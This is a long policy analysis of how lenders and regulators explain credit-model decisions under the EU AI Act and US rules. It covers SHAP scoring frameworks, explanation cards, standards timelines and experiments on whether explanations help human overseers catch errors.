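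Suppose the loan applicant learns that she needs a high income and low debt. Her income has since risen, so she borrows privately from a relative, clears her debts the day before she applies, and borrows again afterwards. Her score rises, but she is no more likely to repay. If she pays off the debts for good, however, she has followed the bank's advice, and the bank should be willing to lend to her. Gaming is therefore mainly a problem with features that people can change without changing their risk of default. The bank can often deal with it by checking those features more carefully. Gaming doesn't justify withholding a feature such as age, which nobody can change.

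The risk of copying depends on how much a company discloses. Anyone who could enter all eight possible applicants would have the complete loan model. One letter about a model with hundreds of features reveals very little, but thousands of letters or unlimited queries could reveal much more.

Courts have not accepted secrecy as an automatic reason to withhold information. The Court of Justice leaves it to an authority or court to weigh disputed material, and Nannini mentions a Dutch appeal court that did not let Uber and Ola rely on trade secrets to deny drivers access to their data. But concerns about secrecy and gaming also give a bank respectable reasons to choose the vaguest true explanation available, which is often the hardest to contest. An applicant who receives a vague letter can't tell whether the bank wanted to protect its model from fraud or avoid a complaint.

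### Fixing the choices in advance

A regulator could take the choice away from the bank by prescribing a method and a reference input. This convention could be useful even if no method is uniquely correct, which is the objection Bordt and colleagues would raise. Accounting rules, for example, can stop a company from choosing a depreciation schedule after seeing which one gives the best profit, even though no schedule gives the true value of an ageing machine. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on specifications for each sector, including the method, the rule for ranking explanations and the random seeds.

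In the loan example, requiring the reference person to be someone the bank would approve is enough to keep income and debt in the letter. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses approved people as references for more realistic credit models. It sorts the features into six groups, so the exact calculation takes only 64 model evaluations for each reference person. But the lender still has some discretion. If the revolving credit group counts against an applicant, the lender could cite a high balance, a low credit limit or heavy use of the limit.

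The two comparisons in the commentary on Regulation B partly limit the choice of explanation, but lenders may use other methods. A weaker rule would let the lender choose its method but require it to disclose that choice, as the explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues would do.

A prescribed method still leaves the lender free to choose the model and prepare the data. A dishonest developer would also know in advance which method to manipulate. Fixing the choices in advance should therefore work well against lenders who would pick a convenient explanation if they could, but less well against those prepared to commit fraud.

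### Letting outsiders examine the model

Bordt and colleagues think explanations are redundant if an examiner has access to the model, because the examiner could test it directly, for instance by using their own data to compare approval rates for men and women. An examiner without access cannot even check that the explanations relate to the model. The bank has no incentive to supply explanations that reveal discrimination, so the examiner would do better to ignore them.

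This is convincing for discrimination but less so for individual refusals. An audit might show that a model treats women fairly as a group without explaining why the bank refused one woman. The examiner could also use the access to check the bank's letter to her. If the letter said she was refused only because of her debt, one query with low debt would return a score of 40 and show that the letter was false. Where false letters carry a penalty, that check gives the bank a reason to be accurate, so access makes explanations more useful. Access would help less against a letter that is true but selective. Examining a large model also takes staff and money, even when the code is open.

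Another option is to require several explanations. Several feature attributions would probably confuse an applicant, because many data scientists do not know how to choose between them. Several counterfactuals are easier to use, because they are separate true statements and cannot contradict one another. However, the rule would have to specify which ones the bank must include, or the bank could still choose only convenient ones.

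*GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for groups of cases in which different methods agree. In the loan formula, people with high debt never get the 30-point bonus, so comparisons within that group generally give a high income the same 10 points. This answer is more stable, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much more her income would count if she also reduced her debt.

The bank could also let the applicant query the model herself, perhaps through a calculator on its website. She would then choose the questions, which answers Bordt and colleagues' objection most directly. If the model used three features, she could learn everything she needs in a few minutes, but if it used hundreds, she would hardly know where to begin. Unlimited queries would also help people copy or game the model. A limited number of queries about features she can understand would be a reasonable compromise.

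### What EU supervisors and US appeal reviewers can already do

The AI Act already gives market surveillance authorities considerable access to high-risk systems, including remote access to data sets where appropriate. Under Article 74, they can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and other checks were not enough. For a bank's loan model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request technical testing of a system when the documentation does not show whether someone has broken the law.

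An authority that tests the loan model can compute as many explanations as it likes, using any reference input. But it will have little to enforce against most Annex III systems before December 2027. Nannini also reports warnings that transparency rights may achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to examine complex systems.

These powers do not give the applicant a right to query the model or to receive several explanations. She can complain to the authority under Article 85, but it only has to take her complaint into account in its supervision, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from showing her what it finds. Supervisors also cannot simply prescribe a method for letters under Article 86. The Act's technical standards can specify how providers comply with Articles 13 and 14, but they do not cover Article 86. A standard for the tools that loan officers use might still improve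 the letters, since a bank is likely to use the same tool to produce them.

In the United States, budget office memo M-25-21 requires agencies to offer human review and appeals for high-impact AI but doesn't prescribe how a reviewer should examine the model. A reviewer inside an agency could ask staff to rerun a case with different data or compute explanations with several reference inputs, unless the vendor's contract prevents it. Farmers refused a federal loan can appeal to the Agriculture Department's National Appeals Division, whose hearing officers are independent of the loan office and can subpoena evidence. A farmer could ask for the score the model would give with a corrected debt figure.

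An appeal reviewer can't set a method for the whole government, but the budget office could in its guidance. Agency officials also gain less than a bank from a convenient explanation, although they may still want to defend their decision. The farmer's main difficulty is likely to come earlier, because the law requires the farmer to prove that the decision was wrong, and the loan office no longer has to disclose that a model was involved.

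## How post-hoc explanations could be tested and guaranteed

Many objections to post-hoc explanations concern what the recipient cannot know. An applicant cannot tell whether a letter describes the model accurately, or how far she can rely on its advice. A vendor or bank could reduce this uncertainty by testing its explanations and reporting the results. Researchers have proposed ways to score explanation methods against the AI Act before a provider chooses one, and to attach a guarantee to each explanation the method produces. European standards bodies are writing standards on transparency and human oversight that may determine how much testing providers do.

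### Scoring ten methods against the Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues published a framework that gives each explanation method a score between 0 and 1 for each set of duties in the Act. They began with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and concentrated on those that at least ten of the surveys cited. They rated ten methods from 1 (the property is absent) to 5 (fully present) on seven properties:

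- for faithfulness, whether the method names only features that influenced the output (no false positives), leaves out only irrelevant ones (no false negatives), and covers the model's whole rationale (completeness)
- for robustness, whether similar cases get similar explanations (stability), and whether the method resists manipulation
- for complexity, whether the explanation is short (sparsity), and how detailed it is

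A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties get a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. For Article 86, stability, sparsity and the absence of false positives and false negatives are mandatory, while resistance to manipulation is partly required. Completeness gets no weight, which fits the article's wording, since it requires an explanation of only the "main elements" of a decision.

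A filter then removes methods with the wrong scope. Article 86 concerns one decision the bank has already taken, so partial dependence plots, which describe a model's overall behaviour, get no score. Annex IV requires a general description in advance, which rules out LIME and counterfactual methods such as DiCE.

Within each group of properties, the score is a weighted average,

group score = Σ λ · (rating / 5) / Σ λ

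where λ is the legal weight. The final score is the plain average of the groups that the provision requires. For Article 86, SHAP has ratings of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness and 3 for sparsity, which gives

- faithfulness: (1 · 1.0 + 1 · 1.0) / 2 = 1.00
- robustness: (1 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80
- complexity: 0.60

and an average of 0.80. LIME's ratings are 2 and 2, 1 and 1, and 3, so its group scores are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60 and its average is 0.40. The table adds DiCE and Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output.

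| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also comes first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11 and Annex IV, with 0.76.

### How much the scores can bear

ChatGPT proposed the first set of ratings, but Sovrano and colleagues reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. The final ratings are still three experts' judgments of published work rather than measurements.

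The experts rated the methods by comparing them with one another, so a 5 means a method did better than the others on the list. Sovrano and colleagues therefore deny that a high score proves compliance. But elsewhere they describe the score as "a percentage of regulatory alignment", which relative ratings cannot support. A bank using SHAP, which scores 0.80, has not necessarily met 80 per cent of its duty. The scale also slightly inflates scores, because dividing by five gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks. If the lowest rating counted as zero, SHAP would score 0.75 and LIME 0.25.

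SHAP's top rating for faithfulness is open to dispute. Sovrano and colleagues note that it applies only to exact values, and even exact values can assign zero to a feature that matters. In the loan example, income gets zero when the reference person also has a low income, which looks much like a false negative. If both of SHAP's faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, its score would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The gap between SHAP's 4 and LIME's 1 for resistance to manipulation is also surprisingly wide, since the attack by Slack and colleagues fooled both.

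Sovrano and colleagues tested whether their rankings were stable by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2. The order of the methods did not change. But they varied only the weights, not the ratings, which are the more doubtful part of the calculation.

Averaging causes a deeper problem because it lets a strength make up for a failure. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 because its short rules offset its stability rating, which is the lowest possible, even though the framework treats stability as mandatory. A court would be unlikely to excuse a false statement in a refusal letter because the letter was short.

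Minimum ratings would prevent this, and Sovrano and colleagues mention them but don't set any. Requiring at least a 2 on every mandatory property would remove Anchors, LIME and DiCE from the Article 86 list. Excluding DiCE would be odd, since it produces the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. DiCE gets a 1 for stability because repeated runs produce different counterfactuals, but each of them can be true. Article 86 doesn't mention stability, and the case for making it mandatory is weaker for counterfactuals than for attributions.

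Finally, the framework rates a method, not its results on a particular model. SHAP would score 0.80 for both an additive model and the loan formula, although its values are much easier to misread for the loan formula. The framework is therefore most useful for shortlisting methods. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that lawyers and engineers use the table of legal requirements as a checklist when they negotiate over a system. The table would also suit the assessment of interpretation measures that Annex IV requires from providers. They leave trials on real deployments to future work.

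### A counterfactual with a stated range

Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in June 2026. A card accompanies a single explanation and tells the recipient in plain words which conclusions she can draw from it. The issuer has to work these out in advance, so the recipient no longer needs to guess.

Their loan card comes from a model trained on German credit data. The card first gives the reason the system refused the loan, a lack of savings, and suggests opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks. It then gives the range within which this advice holds. The applicant may save more than 100 marks, but the advice holds only if they don't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, while a new job or another dependant might change the result. Finally, the card describes the other applicants who would get the same advice, who are those under 26.5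 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 marks.

An ordinary counterfactual can omit a warning like the one about the checking account. The advice to save 100 marks is true, but an applicant who followed it and also opened a checking account might be refused again. On a second card, for a model that predicts income, the advice to one person is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The card's guarantee does not cover a person who goes on to a doctorate.

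The guarantee behind these statements is a box around the counterfactual. If x_C is the suggested profile, f the model's score and t the threshold for approval, the counterfactual is stable when there are lower limits l and upper limits u such that

l < x_C < u, and f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

Every profile inside the box gets approved. Günther and colleagues define a similar box around the applicant's current profile. Everyone in that second box is refused, and the same change would reverse the refusal for any of them.

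They prove that a counterfactual is informative with either box but not without one. Their test of informativeness considers all the models compatible with what the applicant knows, and measures how well these models could fit labels assigned by coin flips to randomly drawn people. An informative explanation rules out enough models to lower that figure. One approved profile rules out too few, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points and vary freely between them. Adding that more savings would never hurt is not enough either, because that covers only a line, and randomly drawn people almost never fall exactly on it. A box has volume, so it covers people who might really apply.

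The theorem sets no minimum size for the box, so a counterfactual that holds only for savings between 100 and 101 marks would count as informative even though nobody could use it. The card addresses this by printing the limits, so the applicant can see how narrow they are.

Finding the box is easy in the published examples because the models are single decision trees. Each branch on the way to an approval sets a limit, such as savings above 100 marks, and the limits together form the box. The model gives the same result everywhere inside it, so the guarantee is exact. In the boosted trees that lenders commonly use, no single branch determines the result, so a provider would have to search for such a box and might find only a very small one.

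The provider could also test a range by sampling. If it draws 300 random profiles from the stated range and the model approves all of them, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that the model would refuse fewer than 1 per cent of such profiles. This is useful evidence, but it supports a weaker promise than the one on the published card, because this applicant could still be among those refused.

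### A card for SHAP values

The medical card is for a doctor who wants to know whether to trust a model's prediction of heart disease. In the example, a 43-year-old patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22, and a chart of many patients shows these values rising with age. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older, but this may be false when features interact.

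The card covers only patients who resemble this one, using a box defined by the 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values and draws a line through them. It then varies each patient's age in the model, records how the prediction changes, and adds dotted lines for the largest and smallest changes. The chart of SHAP values is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction for such patients if the dotted lines lie close together, but not if they lie far apart.

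The first of two results that support this card concerns stability. SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's score and the average score, so if each value Φⱼ varies by at most εⱼ among similar patients, the score can vary by at most the sum of the εⱼ. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 0.30 and the tolerances sum to 0.10. The doctor then knows that every similar patient scores between 0.20 and 0.40, which a single set of SHAP values would not show.

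The second result concerns interactions. If a feature's SHAP value hardly depends on the other features, meaning that the variance left over once the feature is known averages at most ε for each of the d features, a model that simply adds up one function per feature can imitate the real one in that region with

mean squared error ≤ d² · ε

With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 features and the same ε, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing on that scale. The real error may be much smaller, and Günther and colleagues recommend estimating it directly. That estimate would be more useful than the theorem for the large models that lenders use.

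The SHAP card is much harder to read than the loan card, as its designers admit, and they hope someone will develop a simpler one. They have not yet tested either card on users.

### What a card would tell the refused applicant

An ordinary counterfactual would tell the applicant in the loan example that with a high income and low debt she would have scored 80. A card could read as follows:

> The bank refused your application because your income is low and your debt is high. With a high income and low debt, the model would approve you. You need both changes, because either one alone would leave you below the threshold. This remains true if you change jobs. Other applicants with a low income and high debt receive the same advice.

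Each sentence is correct for the formula. A new job would lower her improved score from 80 to 70, still well above 50. The third sentence would keep her from spending a year raising only her income, a mistake that relying on the Shapley value of −25 could lead her to make. A SHAP card would show the loan officer the same problem. Across all eight possible people, the line through income's SHAP values rises by 25 points from low to high income, while the dotted lines would show actual changes of 10 to 40 points.

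The card would also make the bank's statement easier to test. A supervisor with access to the model could enter any profile within the stated range, and a single refusal would prove the card false. A bare counterfactual covers only one profile, so the supervisor would have much less to check.

Some gaps would remain. The sentence about changing jobs could make her think the bank ignored her tenure, although her tenure added 10 points to her score. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, she must be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so the bank would have to mention tenure separately. With a larger model, the bank could still choose the least awkward of several counterfactuals and write a faultless card for it. The guarantee also covers only the present model, so the advice may no longer hold if the bank retrains the model before she reapplies. A careful bank would put an expiry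 date on the card or commit to honouring the advice for a certain time.

Günther and colleagues make the modest legal claim that cards could help providers meet Article 13, because cards help deployers interpret individual outputs and state the limits of the explanation. Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, and a bank could use the vendor's card to write its letter. This would partly solve the problem of banks that cannot examine the models they buy. But Article 13 does not require vendors to supply cards, so the bank would have to ask for one in its contract, unless a technical standard made cards or something like them normal practice.

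### What following a standard would achieve

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, this means authorities presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. A vendor could then point to the standard to show what it means to "interpret" an output, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why the system still fell short.

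The presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard. The European Commission first reviews the text to decide whether to publish the reference, according to its *General FAQ*. This can take months. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, listed the quality management standard EN 18286 as published in July 2026. The Commission announced the Official Journal reference only on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

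The presumption does not cover Article 86, so a vendor's full compliance with a transparency standard would not establish that a bank's letter to an applicant is "clear and meaningful". It also would not help the bank against a claim under the GDPR.

### The state of the standards

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

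The two standards that matter most for explanations are Part 2 (transparency) and Part 3 (human oversight) of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. On 3 November 2026, *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German technical association VDE, still described Part 2 as a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a September 2026 draft of Part 3 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Part 1, on logging, went out for public comment in May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives 30 May 2027 as its expected publication date. If the other parts keep a similar pace, providers will have about six months between publication and the start of the duties in December 2027, and the Commission will have to complete its review in the same period.

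To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. They would then leave comments from the consultation until the next version. A consumer group that asked for a faithfulness test in the transparency standard might therefore get no response before the first edition is published. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make it more transparent.

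### Methods and thresholds in the standards

According to the public summary of Part 2, in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The summary doesn't mention any explanation method or accuracy threshold. It describes the standard as not specific to any sector, which makes a numerical threshold unlikely, because an error that is harmless in a system that sorts exam papers might be unacceptable in one that refuses benefits.

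The draft on logging, which is part of the same series, requires the provider to decide how traceable its system must be by answering questions about the possible harm, such as whether it is irreversible. The answers determine which further requirements apply. If Part 2 takes the same approach, a vendor of credit models would have to assess how much explanation its customers need and justify that assessment, but could still choose SHAP, counterfactuals or a scorecard.

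International standards on the subject already exist. Portail Qualité lists a 2025 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, on the objectives of explainability and approaches to it. The transparency standard ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that different stakeholders might need about an AI system (ISO, 2025). Vendors can use a taxonomy as a reminder to state the limits of their explanations, but not to determine whether a given explanation is accurate enough. Neither document by itself creates a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

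Germany has gone into more detail. A 2023 guide to explainability, listed in AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers suitable methods for every stage of a model's life but, by its own description, "is not a requirements specification". In August 2026, the German institute DIN published a free 78-page specification, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), whose title suggests that the requirements vary with the use of the system.

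A European standard could improve explanations without prescribing a method or a numerical threshold. It could require any provider that supplies an explanation tool to state the range within which each explanation holds and record how it tested that range. The vendor of the loan model could then keep using SHAP, but would have to tell the loan officer that a high income can add anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

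## Whether explanations help people oversee AI decisions

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so a vendor could test its explanation tool thoroughly, state the range within which each explanation holds, and still not know whether the tool helps loan officers notice a wrong score. Testing oversight requires giving officers the tool, including some wrong scores, and counting how many they catch.

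### Understanding, trust and correction

Suppose another applicant to the bank has a high income, low debt and a short job tenure, so the loan formula should give her a score of 70. The bank's records wrongly show high debt, so she scores 30 and is refused. An experiment with loan officers could measure whether they can predict how the model scores other people (understanding), whether they are willing to rely on the model (trust), or whether they overrule this refusal (correction).

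Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. An officer who knows the formula by heart can confirm that 30 is the right score for the recorded data, but may check nothing further. Trust also differs from behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes trust as a willingness to rely on a system, and overreliance as accepting its incorrect output.

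Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about people correcting an AI system's mistakes. But a loan officer who overruled every refusal the system recommended would reverse all the wrongful ones and also lend to many people who can't repay. Good studies therefore report how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice.

Article 14 warns about automation bias, which is over-reliance on a system's output. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among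 inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

Many studies of explanations can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but used only cases in which the advice was correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies, most of which found that explanations improved understanding and trust. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including misclassified cases. Two of these found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the deliberate errors.

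### Apartment prices and a fully visible formula

An explanation can describe a model exactly and still make people worse at catching the model's errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This explanation was completely accurate because the formula was the model itself.

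People who saw the formula with two features understood the model best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. In the first experiment, they were also a quarter of a point more confident in the predictions, on a five-point scale, than people given an eight-feature black box. But they did not follow the predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

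When the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see its formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted participants from the odd layout. Two further experiments support this explanation. The effect disappeared when participants estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model, and it essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of rooms.

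The participants were not professionals, and the experiments used a single type of model. Even so, the result complicates Rudin's argument that a judge who can read a model will notice what it leaves out and adjust for it. Participants could see that the two-feature formula ignored bedrooms, yet they adjusted less. The researchers, however, used the large value the formula put on bathrooms to predict which apartments it would misprice. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for weaknesses than to an officer with a queue of applications.

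### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (performance of people with AI − performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither showing an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

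This is fairly strong evidence against expecting much from explanations in general, though not against every design. The experiments varied widely, and the analysis measured overall performance, so if an explanation helped people catch errors but also led them to overrule correct outputs more often, the two effects could cancel out.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time but people only 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. As models improve, more human oversight will probably be done by people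 who are worse than the AI at the task. Their oversight may still be worthwhile if they catch rare but very harmful errors, which have little effect on average accuracy.

### Following good advice and following bad advice

Two experiments examine correct and wrong AI advice separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 members of the public to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them also saw reasons in ordinary language. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. GPT-4 provided a bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses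 with short justifications.

| Task and explanation | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Car prices, written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Radiology, diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Radiology, list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges for radiology depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. For the list, the figures are how often radiologists chose the top diagnosis.

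In the car experiment, explanations made people more accurate without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. The AI was right in three cases out of four, so accepting every recommendation would have given 75 per cent accuracy. Without explanations, people followed 69.9 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice, so they were about 62 per cent accurate (0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0). With explanations, they were about 65 per cent accurate, and the whole gain came from following correct advice more often.

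Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but barely when it is compared with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong advice about equally often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of the time instead of 75). The accuracy advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant in the smaller set of cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although that set excluded some of the cases where help mattered most.

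*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model did not make people more accurate. People who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

None of these experiments shows that people are better at rejecting wrong advice when it comes with an explanation than when it comes alone. Mishra and colleagues offer a plausible reason, that the explanations described how the AI had reached its answer but gave people no new evidence about the car. The loan officer is better placed if the explanation names debt and the applicant's bank statements are in the file, because the officer can compare the two and find the wrong entry. If the explanation names a feature the officer cannot check, it can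 only make the score sound more or less convincing.

### Recruiters, bankers and clinicians

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a trial of human oversight run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the trial, 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The staff earned more if the person they chose repaid more money or did better at a work task.

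About a third of the staff decided alone. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both groups with an AI saw a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics, which the researchers had derived with LIME, so those using the generic AI could see that being male counted in an applicant's favour. The researchers had also told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

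Staff who used the generic AI followed its recommendations as readily as others followed those of the fair one. Staff who decided alone had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, while the generic AI led staff to discriminate against women. In a summary of the trial, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

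However, Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, staff chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. A bank's officers could therefore ignore much of the model's useful advice and still absorb some of its bias.

The trial measured participants' choices, and so whether they corrected the AI. But everyone who had an AI also saw explanations, so the trial can't show whether the grades helped or made things worse. Visible grades and an explicit warning were not enough to ensure correction. In follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An explanation is little use to an officer who recognises a discriminatory output but thinks objecting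 is someone else's job.

Evidence from other professions is either more limited or similar. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI, and by people with AI. In medicine, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations may not have caused that fall, but they did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

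### Whether better design would help

Defenders of explanations can reply that most experiments tested poor explanations on untrained people who had little reason to pay attention. This reply has some merit. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that they did not.

One suggestion is to show people the case for a different conclusion. Of the two studies that found safety benefits in the medical-imaging review, one used contrasting "judicial" explanations and the other deliberately added friction to the decision. But the list of five diagnoses shown to radiologists also presented alternatives, and it produced the most overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues think the list may have looked complete, so radiologists stopped considering anything that wasn't on it. To help, alternatives probably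 have to come with reasons that people can weigh against each other.

Showing uncertainty is easier, since many models already produce a probability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people doing visual reasoning tasks recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw predicted probabilities, but the differences between types of support were not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from showing confidence.

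Training with feedback looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. People who saw explanations without this feedback did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). Those who had both tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. This compares studies that differed in many other ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally.

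Feedback is also hard to get in lending. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could train officers on old loans with known results, but practice on ordinary cases may not be enough. The participants in the first apartment experiments had practised on ten ordinary apartments and seen the real price of each, and the formula still made them worse at judging the unusual one. Training should therefore include unusual cases in which the model is wrong.

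### Consequences for Article 14 and US agencies

A faithful explanation tool can help a provider show that overseers are able to interpret an output correctly. On this evidence, it does little to show that they will notice a malfunction or resist automation bias. A provider that offers SHAP charts as its main safeguard against wrong scores should have to test whether the charts help overseers catch those scores.

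In a policy brief on the draft Act, the German research institute ZEW (2023) proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The final Act doesn't prescribe such a test, but many vendors could run one. One group of loan officers would see only scores, another would see scores with explanations, and both would judge cases that include known errors. If officers normally override 40 per cent of wrong scores, each group would need to make roughly 390 decisions on wrong scores for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. That is about forty officers per group, each judging ten such cases. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

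Without a requirement of this kind, vendors may settle for explanations that only look compliant. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, technical and compliance experts about the Act. Some feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy vague rules.

Deployers can improve human oversight without better explanations. A bank, for example, can have officers record their own view of an application before they see the score, flag unusual applicants, and tell staff clearly when to overrule the model. It can also track how often staff overrule it, and for which applicants, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, because officers may favour people like themselves.

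The same measures suit US agencies, which must train the operators of high-impact AI and offer human review under memo M-25-21. Training staff to read explanations would improve their understanding, but they also need practice at rejecting wrong outputs. When a farmer appeals a farm-loan refusal, the reviewer should read the farmer's evidence and form a view before looking at the score. A reviewer who starts from the score and a persuasive explanation of it may repeat the original mistake.

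## Explaining decisions made with large language models

A large language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generates its reply one token at a time, computing each from the prompt and the reply so far. Unlike a credit model, it has no fixed list of features, so engineers must adapt methods such as SHAP to explain its output.

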